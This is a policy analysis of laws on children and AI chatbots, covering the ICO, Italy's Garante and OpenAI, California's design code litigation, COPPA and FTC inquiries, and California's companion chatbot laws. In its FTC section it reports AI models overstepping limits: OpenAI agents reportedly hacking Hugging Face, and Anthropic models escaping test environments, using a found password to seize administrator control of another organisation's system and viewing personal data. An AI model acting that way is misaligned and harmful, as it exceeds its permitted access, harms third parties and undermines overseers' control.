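Guidance specific to generative AI is still to come. The ICO's May 2026 plans include a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on AI agents (ICO, 2026). An ICO official said the same month that the regulator was interested in how chatbots gather and use people's data over time (Brandstätter, 2026). The children's rights group 5Rights argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that the existing code could already do this if the ICO enforced it more strongly. The Snap case partly supports this argument. The ICO needed no new law to investigate a chatbot, and the threat of an order led to a serious assessment, but only nine months after launch.

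### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy had no design code, so its data protection authority, the Garante, relied directly on the GDPR. On March 30, 2023, it imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on ChatGPT, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. One of the Garante's complaints was that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. The Garante made an age check one of the conditions for lifting the order.

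OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later. New users had to enter a birthdate, and existing users had to confirm that they were adults, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent. A child could pass either check by lying, but a national regulator had made a frontier developer change how people signed in to its main product.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues, 2025), the violations included training on personal data without a proper legal basis, poor transparency, and a lack of effective age verification, which had exposed minors to inappropriate content.

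The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled it on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases, and by then Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI, as *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

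The judgment therefore doesn't establish that asking for a birthdate was enough. DLA Piper concludes from recent decisions by Britain's ICO that the regulator will not accept self-declared age alone where children may encounter harmful content.

### California's code and the objection to risk reports

California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, with many of the same standards as the British code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect. It argued mainly that the act violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it.

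The act required companies to write a data protection impact assessment for each service that children were likely to use. They had to consider, among other things, whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", whether its algorithms could harm them, and whether it used features to extend use. They then had to make a plan, with a timeline, to reduce the risks before children got access. The state attorney general could demand copies of the assessments, and intentional violations carried penalties of up to $7,500 per child.

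In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals kept this requirement blocked, finding in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) that it probably violated the First Amendment on its face. The court first objected that the report made companies "opine on potential harm to children". Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, points out that this objection applied even though only the attorney general would read the report. The court also saw the requirement as indirect censorship, because California was "delegating the controversial question" of what might harm children to companies (quoted by AEI), and a company facing large penalties would have good reason to remove lawful material to be safe.

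The state replied that the act concerned only the risks of a company's "data management practices", a phrase the statute does use, and not content. But the judges held that the act's questions "require consideration of content or proxies for content", as Byte Back (2024) reports. The state's argument looks stronger for some questions, such as whether a service collects sensitive information about children. Answering that requires no view on what children should read, and a report limited to such questions would probably stand a better chance in court.

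The first risk listed in Snap's fifth data protection impact assessment is that My AI may give "biased, inappropriate, potentially harmful or misleading responses". The UK's ICO regarded that analysis as evidence of compliance, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a US law that forced Snap to write it would probably compel speech.

The same three judges ruled on other parts of the act on March 12, 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). They lifted the injunction against the definition of covered services and the duty to estimate users' ages because NetChoice had not shown that these were unconstitutional across the law's full range of uses. They continued to block the ban on "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) and four restrictions on the use of children's data because it was unclear what those provisions prohibited. The DPIA requirement was not part of this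 appeal and remains blocked. The case then returned to the trial court.

Both sides could present the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a success. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. Johnson (2026), who advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the act, writes in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attempts to invalidate California's child safety laws. The ruling may have little practical effect on companies for now. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the state had agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge, and that the act could therefore remain unenforceable for some time.

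The vagueness ruling also affects the central idea of the British code, because California's data rules include exceptions for uses in "the best interests of children". *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggests deleting that phrase and adds that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the disputed terms. Holland & Knight warns that NetChoice could now challenge the codes in some other states that do use them. A broad standard causes less trouble in Britain, where the ICO explains it at length and can give a company time to comply, than in a statute that sets a penalty for each affected child.

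### Other laws that require risk reports

The DPIA ruling matters well beyond social media. By National Law Review's count, 18 of 20 state privacy laws required similar assessments for some high-risk uses of data. Tech Policy Press suggests that a risk-based approach like the design codes' may suit chatbots better than rules about categories of content, though it calls the approach underspecified and hard to enforce. The Ninth Circuit blocked the part of California's code that came closest to this approach.

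Chatbots make the problem harder to avoid. A company can assess a video app's location tracking without discussing any video, but most of what a chatbot does is produce replies, so an assessment of its risks to children will almost inevitably concern content. If courts decided that chatbot output is not protected speech, the censorship argument would be weaker, but the problem would remain because the report would still be the company's speech. The risk assessments under Adam's Law could face the same objection.

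Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring companies to disclose facts. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court decision on advertising by lawyers, governments have more freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that a state could therefore require chatbot companies to publish the risks they have identified, their safeguards and how they test them. It could also require figures on how many minors use a chatbot, how long they spend on it and how often they type words such as "suicide". He considers it much riskier to force a company to call its product "harmful to minors". Thayer, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, favours regulation. His distinction between facts and judgments is less clear than it appears, because a company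 must decide what counts as a risk before it can publish the risks it has identified. Counting words avoids that judgment, but it requires the company to monitor children's messages and shows little about whether the chatbot's replies did any harm.

Frontier AI laws raise a similar question. Much of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose describes their own conduct, but a prediction about whether a model could help someone build a weapon is closer to an opinion, and it partly concerns what the model might say. A developer could cite the 2024 ruling to challenge a requirement to publish such predictions. The state would have a stronger defense than California had in NetChoice's case, because mass casualties are a far narrower and less disputed category of harm than content that might be bad for children. Assessments of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape its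 developer's control would be even easier to defend, because they concern what the model does rather than which ideas it expresses.

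## COPPA and the Federal Trade Commission

While California's design code remains in court, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law passed in 1998, already limits what chatbot companies may do with young children's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it through a rule that took effect in 2000. COPPA governs personal information, not content, and covers only children under 13. It did not apply to Sewell Setzer's or Adam Raine's conversations because both were too old.

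### Why it paid not to know

A company has duties under COPPA if its service is "directed to children", or if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting or maintaining personal information from a child. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* lists the factors the FTC considers in deciding whether a service is directed to children, including subject matter, animated characters, music, advertising, and evidence about the actual and intended audience. A general-purpose assistant probably isn't directed to children, but a companion app full of cartoon characters might be. The FTC can also apply the criteria to part of a service, so a homework tutor for eight-year-olds inside an ordinary assistant could fall under COPPA even if the rest of the assistant did not.

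A company covered by COPPA must notify parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. It can, for example, ask the parent for a signed form, a card payment or a video call with trained staff. It can also check the parent's government identification, which it must then delete promptly. Parents can later review the data and refuse further use of it.

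All this is slow and expensive, and some parents will say no. A company with a general-purpose assistant avoids all of it as long as it doesn't know that a user is a child, and COPPA does not require the company to ask anyone's age. If it does ask and a child answers "12", its duties begin. So for years the cheapest policy was to set a minimum age of 13 in the terms of service and not check too closely who signed up. This fits the American survey in which more than a third of 9-year-olds had used AI in their free time, but the survey doesn't prove that COPPA was the cause, because children lie about their ages and companies have other reasons to like easy sign-ups.

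The rule is somewhat stricter for a "mixed audience" service, which is directed to children but does not have them as its main audience. With a few exceptions, such a service must find out whether a visitor is under 13 before it collects personal information, and must do so neutrally, without encouraging a false answer. Asking for a birthdate is enough. The FTC declined to require stronger checks when it amended the rule in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), saying it lacked the evidence to judge their benefits and burdens. Britain's Children's Code gives companies less reason to avoid learning users' ages, because it applies wherever children are likely to use a service.

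The knowledge test is hard to apply to chatbots because people tell them so much. A child who wants help with fractions may mention being in fifth grade. The rule does not define actual knowledge, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. The company could argue that no employee saw the message. The FTC could answer that the company built a system to interpret every message and adapt its replies to it. If a phone or app store sends the company an age signal, the company has much less room to argue that it did not know.

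### What changed in 2025

The FTC began reviewing the rule in July 2019, more than three years before the launch of ChatGPT. It asked for comments on educational technology, voice-enabled devices and general platforms that host material for children. The FTC published the amended rule, the first revision since 2013, in April 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it.

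The change most often associated with AI applies only to sharing children's data with third parties. The amended rule lets parents agree to a company's own collection and use of data while refusing to let it share the data, unless the sharing is integral to the service. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) records that the FTC, in commentary published with the rule, wrote that disclosing children's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral and requires consent. A company that wants to give children's conversations to another firm for training therefore needs the parent's separate consent.

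The commentary does not give parents a similar choice about a company's own training. Such training still requires parental consent, and the notice to the parent must explain how the company intends to use the data. But the rule does not expressly require the company to let a child use the chatbot if the parent consents to everything except training. A parent might invoke the ban on making children disclose more information than an activity reasonably requires, but that provision limits what a child must disclose and barely addresses what the company does with the information afterwards.

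This difference favours frontier developers with their own consumer products. A developer that trains on conversations from its own assistant can ask parents for a single consent. A small companion app that sends messages to that developer's model can treat the developer as a service provider only while the developer uses the messages just to run the app. If the developer also trains on them, it becomes a third party, and the app needs the separate consent.

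The amendments also added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, to the definition of personal information. When a child uses a chatbot's voice mode, the recording already counted as personal information, and a voiceprint made from it now does too. A narrow exception covers recordings that a company deletes immediately after responding to the child's request, but not recordings it keeps for training.

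Under eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company may keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary. The text reproduced by EdLaw, an online collection of education law, adds that the company may not keep it indefinitely. The company must publish a written policy stating why it collects the data, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. The possibility that old conversations could improve a future model would be a weak business need, and it provides no timeframe for deletion. These limits can conflict with newer duties to keep records of conversations, such as the three-year requirement in Adam's Law.

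The rule leaves open what happens to a model already trained on a child's messages. It defines deletion as removing information so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. A company usually could not retrieve a particular conversation from a trained model. But models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, so a parent could reasonably ask whether the company has deleted the data.

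### Data collected to check ages

COPPA also made it harder to check users' ages. A company might estimate a user's age from a photograph, but a photograph of a child is personal information, so if the user turned out to be 11, the company would have needed a parent's permission before collecting it. During the review, one company asked the FTC to exempt photographs collected for this purpose. The FTC replied in 2025 that it had not proposed such an exemption and did not intend to. It added that the rule does not cover information about age from a source other than the child, such as a reliable third-party platform.

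In February 2026 the FTC issued a policy statement saying that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age, provided they delete the data promptly, use it for nothing else, and meet certain other conditions. This removes much of the legal risk for a company that wants to know its users' ages, but the company still takes on COPPA's other duties once it learns that a user is a child. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, and the FTC's statement does not bind them.

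### One conversation before and after the company learns the user's age

Suppose a 12-year-old signs up for a general-purpose assistant with her email address and a false birthdate. She uses it for algebra and sometimes writes about arguments with her mother. Three months later, her father emails the company to say how old she is.

| What the company might do | It does not know her age | It knows, but has no parental consent | It knows, and a parent has consented |
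|---|---|---|---|
| Store her conversations | COPPA sets no limit | It must stop collecting new ones and has little basis for keeping old ones | It may keep them for the period in its written policy |
| Train its own models on them | COPPA sets no limit | No | Yes, if the notice to the parent described this use |
| Give them to another company for training | COPPA sets no limit | No | Only with separate consent |

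Other laws and the company's own promises may still restrict it in the first case. Once the father's email arrives, the company can no longer plausibly deny knowing her age. Her messages, including what she wrote about her mother, count as personal information because the company stores them with her email address.

The rule requires consent before any use of a child's information, so the company should leave the three months of earlier conversations out of its next training run. If it has already trained a model on them, that training did not violate COPPA at the time, and the rule does not expressly require the company to retrain the model.

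The company may well close the account, because that is cheaper than obtaining consent. The girl can then open another with a different email address and the same false birthdate, and COPPA will again set no limit on what the company does with her conversations.

### The orders to seven companies

The FTC can investigate harms that COPPA does not cover. On September 11, 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) lists them as Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies.

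The FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor their chatbots. According to CBS News' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbot companions and their effects on children*, it also asked what they had done to evaluate the chatbots' safety as companions, to limit minors' use and the harm to them, and to inform users and parents of the risks. Several of these questions resemble those in a British data protection impact assessment, but the FTC was asking about products already on the market.

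The agency used its power under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act to demand information for market studies. It generally publishes a report at the end, but that can take years (Claims Journal, 2025). Chatbots change much faster, so a report could easily describe models that the companies have since replaced. The orders do not require any change to the product, but they may have had some effect before any report, because a company that has to explain to a regulator how it tests a chatbot with teenagers has a good reason to start testing it.

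### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

A year later, the FTC was investigating two frontier developers over very different problems. It opened the investigation in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In late September an FTC official told Reuters that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The attack made the matter more urgent. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), calls the investigation the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

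On October 14 the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

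Little, if any, of what is publicly known about this investigation concerns children. Curi's list of requested documents does not mention them, and the first article does so only because eight states happened to sue OpenAI on the same day. Documents about safeguards, marketing and privacy could include material on minors, which the FTC could use. But the agency's stated reasons concern security incidents and dangers to consumers generally. The investigation is better evidence of how broadly consumer protection law can apply than of child protection law's influence on frontier AI.

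The FTC has broad authority to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it needs no frontier AI law to do so. A deception case would work much like the states' lawsuits against OpenAI. An unfairness case is harder because the FTC would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

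Anthropic's own disclosures show why that may be difficult. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) summarises the company's filing for a stock market listing, in which Anthropic said that four models had broken out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight, and suspended some of its cybersecurity tests.

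That is a serious safety incident, but the harm to consumers was small. The person whose data the model viewed may never have used an Anthropic product, and the company was testing the model rather than selling it. A regulator concerned with frontier risks would ask why the safeguards failed and what a more capable model might have done. The FTC can demand documents about both questions, but it would have to base a legal case on actual or likely consumer injury or on misleading statements to consumers. Ferguson has suggested another basis, that developers should be liable for harm when their agents' cybersecurity tests result in hacks.

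The investigation also covers METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities and sells nothing to consumers, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR may have better evidence about some incidents than the public does. But companies could become more reluctant to share failed test results with outside evaluators if the FTC might later obtain them.

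Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the investigation in September. In its stock market filing, the company warns that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. It says the FTC's demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. It also says it is unsettled whether the law treats AI systems as products or services, a question also unresolved in the Raines' lawsuit. Companies use such filings to list everything that might go wrong, so these warnings are not predictions.

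Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day and people at other companies also have to testify. But Ferguson both leads the FTC and co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told the whole industry to report and fix safety incidents immediately. That makes it harder to distinguish consumer protection from the administration's wider AI policy.

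## California's two companion chatbot laws

California has passed two statutes about companion chatbots. The first, SB 243, is short and has been in force since January 2026. The second, Adam's Law (SB 1119), is named after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's rules for children with far more detailed ones, most of which take effect in July 2027. A veto, an abandoned ballot measure and five rounds of amendments came between the two laws.

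### SB 243 and the bill Newsom vetoed

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. Several of its duties protect users of every age. An operator must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services.

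When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The knowledge requirement has the same weakness as COPPA's.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including encouraging self-harm or illegal activity and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of SB 1119, reproduces much of his veto message. Newsom supported the bill's goal but feared it would "unintentionally lead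 to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and he promised to work on another bill the next year.

His objection had some force, because a language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough, and a developer could therefore rarely claim that a harmful reply was unforeseeable. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures to prevent" harmful behaviour, a standard that a company can meet even if those measures occasionally fail.

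### The ballot measure

After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, joined OpenAI, whose product it would have restricted, in proposing a 2026 ballot measure. On March 18, a coalition of critics published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The measure's sponsors halted the effort so that the Legislature could address the issue, but their ballot committee was still open in August.

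The measure covered age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement, and Adam's Law covers the same six subjects. The Senate Judiciary Committee instead traces the bill to meetings with interested groups in both houses after the veto. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI helped shape the list of subjects, while legislators settled how strict each duty would be through amendments over the following months. The open ballot committee may also have given legislators a reason to act, because California's legislature generally cannot amend a law passed by voters without their approval.

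Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, introduced SB 1119 in February 2026 as a one-sentence statement of intent and added the full text on March 25. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had a nearly identical bill in the Assembly, and the three later became joint authors of SB 1119. It passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 0.

### How the definition applies to an assistant with memory

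Both laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do, including whether it is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A general-purpose assistant easily gives human-like responses, and it can probably meet a user's social needs if it responds warmly to a student who writes about a quarrel with a friend. With memory, it can ask about the quarrel three days later, which looks very much like sustaining a relationship.

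Eichen and Leong also include the ability to recall past interactions in the test. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed the bill, complained that the definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". If a prosecutor sued TechNet's members, however, they might argue that the definition does not cover such systems.

Turning memory off for children probably wouldn't exempt an assistant from the law. Adam's Law already requires memory to be off for children by default, but a parent can turn it on, so the system can still sustain a relationship. A company would have a better argument for exemption if its assistant had no memory for any user. The definition excludes customer service bots, some workplace tools, video game characters and voice-controlled speakers, but none of these exceptions covers ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the public uses them.

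### What Adam's Law requires

An operator can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children. Such a chatbot would be hard to sell to adults, because it would limit them to one-hour sessions and have no memory until the operator actually knew they were not children. Most companies will probably rely instead on the age signals that phones and app stores send under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act.

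Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits minors must assess the risk of each covered harm, then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. The final text requires the assessment to summarise the results of the operator's evaluations and explain its methods (CalMatters, 2026). An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify that choice.

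The covered harms include severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". The phrase could exclude harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer, although vulnerable children are often the ones most at risk from a chatbot. Physical harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable, so the assessment should cover suicide and self-harm even if most children would never be in danger.

The operator can keep the assessment internal, but it publishes a child safety policy that describes in general terms how it prevents covered harms, identifies users who are likely to be children and complies with the other rules.

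Some of those rules set the defaults for children, which limit memory and time and turn off push notifications. Parents can adjust each default through a linked account and can block access entirely for a child under 16. If no parent links an account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old could not use an assistant for a third hour of revision before an exam.

The fourteen behaviours that operators must try to prevent extend well beyond self-harm and romance. They include discouraging a child from taking breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to hide chatbot use from parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Another is discouraging children from telling an adult about health or safety concerns, which closely matches one of the Raines' allegations. Companies can choose the method of prevention, such as retraining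 the model, changing its standing instructions or filtering its replies.

Operators may not sell a child's personal information. They may use it only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. This could restrict the training of frontier models, because it is hard to see how helping a 15-year-old with homework requires training next year's model on her conversations. A company could argue, however, that training helps maintain the service. Unlike COPPA, the provision covers everyone under 18 and has no general exception for parental consent. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations, but the final law has none.

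An outside auditor must examine whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. The auditor can see any documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but the law does not expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot. The law contains two versions of its audit section. The longer version includes rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. That version applies only if another bill, AB 1405, fails to take effect by January 1, 2027.

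Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left memory on for 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Harmed children can sue for actual damages and court orders, but only over violations of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and chatbot behaviour. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

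| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Operators must determine ages or protect everyone; SB 243's rules for known minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, default settings, and limits on chatbot behaviour and data use begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Operators must have tested their safety controls with children and parents; the Attorney General must have a public complaints system |
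| January 1, 2029 | First audits are due for existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2032 | Audits extend to operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue |

The first two dates appear to leave a six-month gap. The repeal of SB 243's rules for known minors has no delayed start, but the replacement rules do not begin until July. During the gap, neither chatbot law would require break reminders for children or specific measures against sexual content, though SB 243's suicide protocol would remain in force. The practical effect may be small, because companies have little reason to remove safeguards they will soon need again.

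### A model update in August 2027

Suppose a large company runs an assistant that counts as a companion chatbot and lets teenagers use it, and in August 2027 the company replaces the assistant's main model. Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The new model would almost certainly qualify, but a small bug fix would not. An update that only made the assistant's tone more affectionate would be harder to classify, although it could affect a lonely teenager more than an improvement in its mathematics would.

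The company must complete its risk assessment before the new model reaches users in California. If the model powers several similar chatbots, one assessment can cover them all. The company must address the risks it finds and update its child safety policy if the old description is no longer accurate. It must also make sure its crisis protocol and its measures against the fourteen behaviours work with the new model, because safeguards that worked with the old one may fail.

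The first audit is due by January 2029, and the rule requiring an audit before a riskier update applies only after that first audit. In August 2027 the company could therefore release, without outside review, a model that its own assessment rated as more dangerous to children, as long as it took reasonable measures against the risks.

After the first audit, the company must commission another before making any substantial modification that, by its own assessment, increases the risk to children. The company therefore has a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased. The next regular audit might expose a careless assessment, but by then the modified model could have been in use for nearly two years.

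A company that excludes minors avoids almost all of these requirements. It must still determine users' ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but it needs no child safety assessment, safety policy, special defaults or audits. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to keep chatbots available to minors, but excluding minors may be the cheapest way to comply with Adam's Law. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s before that bill existed. A company whose assistant is popular for schoolwork has more to lose by excluding teenagers.

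### What the amendments removed

The bill changed most in its last two weeks. Lawmakers rewrote much of it on August 17 and again on August 28, three days before the final votes.

| Subject | June 25 version | August 17 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General protection | Operators must mitigate any child safety risk | Operators must ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of covered harm to minors | Operators must mitigate risks that their own assessments identify |
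| Timing of audits | Every year, once the Attorney General has adopted regulations | By July 2027, then every two years and before every substantial modification | By January 2029, then every two years and before modifications with an increased assessed risk |
| Attorney General's access | Full report from the auditor | Full report from the auditor | Summary from the operator; full report on request, for cause |
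| Public information on audits | Annual report by the Attorney General | Audit reports with redactions | High-level summary from the operator |
| Researchers' access | Anonymised audit data | Anonymised audit data | None |
| Children's conversations | Deleted within 48 hours by default | Kept for ten years beyond the chatbot's life | Kept for at least three years in some cases involving self-harm |
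| Lawsuits by harmed children | Over any violation, with punitive damages | Over any violation, with punitive damages | Over some violations, without punitive damages |

The general duty against unreasonable risk was in the bill for eleven days. It would have covered dangers outside the list of fourteen behaviours. For example, a chatbot might help a 14-year-old plan a reckless climb without encouraging self-harm. If the child fell, the child could have sued the operator under the August 17 version for failing to prevent an unreasonable risk.

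Under the final law, the operator must take measures only against risks its own assessment identified. If the assessment overlooked dangerous stunts, the child would have a much weaker claim. Adam's Law preserves rights under other laws, so the family could still sue for product liability, but would face the same disputes over defects and causation as the Raines.

The changes to audits weakened public oversight considerably. A company officer must attest that the summary for the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General needs cause to obtain the full report, and the best evidence of cause may be in that report. Consumer complaints or news of a child's death could help establish cause, but both usually come after the harm has occurred.

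The annual public report would have compared compliance across the industry, including several frontier developers' products, and described common failures, emerging risks and effective safeguards. The August 17 version dropped this report but would have required operators to publish their audit reports, except for trade secrets and personal information. The final law contains neither requirement. An estimate by the Assembly Appropriations Committee describes an earlier version of the bill, so it still lists the annual report and the receipt of full audit reports among the state's duties. Legislative analyses from the end of August, which CalMatters reproduces, repeat the estimate.

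Some of the dropped provisions would have caused problems. The August 17 version would have required companies to keep every conversation with a child, including years of ordinary homework questions, creating a serious privacy risk. It also treated each prohibited reply as a separate violation, which is severe when developers cannot fully predict what their system will write.

### Industry's objections and the authors' response

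A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the bill's decision to let young people use AI with protections and to rely on the state's existing age signals. It complained mainly about vague standards, costly audits and excessive liability, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet argued that the bill overlapped with SB 243, which was too new for anyone to know whether it worked.

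In the committee analyses, the legislators behind the bill mostly describe their general aim of protecting children while "allowing for the innovation" that has benefited California. They answered many of the specific objections through amendments. They removed the overlapping parts of SB 243. After American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost of audits, they gave smaller operators until 2032 to begin them. They also dropped punitive damages and replaced a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with one on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Companies may find the new wording easier to apply, but they must still judge how much praise is proportionate, for example when a child shares an essay.

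The time limits remained despite a strong objection from TechNet. It argued that fixed limits replace the operator's assessment of each product's risks, and that any rule must suit a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork as well as a child using a companion app. Ofcom found that far more British children use chatbots for homework than for company, which supports this argument. A time limit is easier to enforce than a ban on emotional dependence, but it applies equally to algebra homework and simulated romance.

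The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, doubted that auditors could judge a chatbot's effects on children when academic researchers had not reached clear conclusions. The final law reduces this problem by directing auditors to the company's policies and internal controls, which they know how to audit. But a company could follow all its policies and still have a chatbot that harms children, particularly if its own tests were poor.

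American Innovators Network also warned that the original sycophancy rule might violate the First Amendment. The Assembly committee's staff replied, quoting the law professor Cass Sunstein, that the Constitution allows the state to stop an AI that is "operating on its own". They added that the bill mostly targeted abhorrent content that would probably expose a human adult to criminal or civil liability. That description fits the rules on sexual material and encouragement of self-harm much better than the rules on flattery, emotional support and claims to have feelings, because an adult can usually praise a child too much without breaking any law.

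The risk assessment could also face the First Amendment objection that succeeded against California's design code. The June version of SB 1119 would have required operators to estimate the likelihood of each harm. The final law requires the results of their evaluations and a description of their methods, which is closer to the factual disclosure that courts tend to allow. But operators must still decide what counts as severe psychological harm before they can test for it, so a challenge to that part could succeed even if the rest survived.

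## Other American states, Congress and the exception for child safety laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists California among twelve states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. California has since added Adam's Law and New York has passed a second law, which makes at least fourteen statutes in the same twelve states. A frontier developer usually offers one assistant in all of these states, so it has to know which chatbots each law covers, whether it must find out users' ages, and how often its model may misbehave before the company is liable. New York, Connecticut and Colorado differ on each of these points.

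### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York passed its first law as part of its 2025 budget. Since November 5, 2025, it has required operators of AI companions to have safety protocols for users in crisis, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, the Hudson Valley Post reported. The law has no additional rules for minors.

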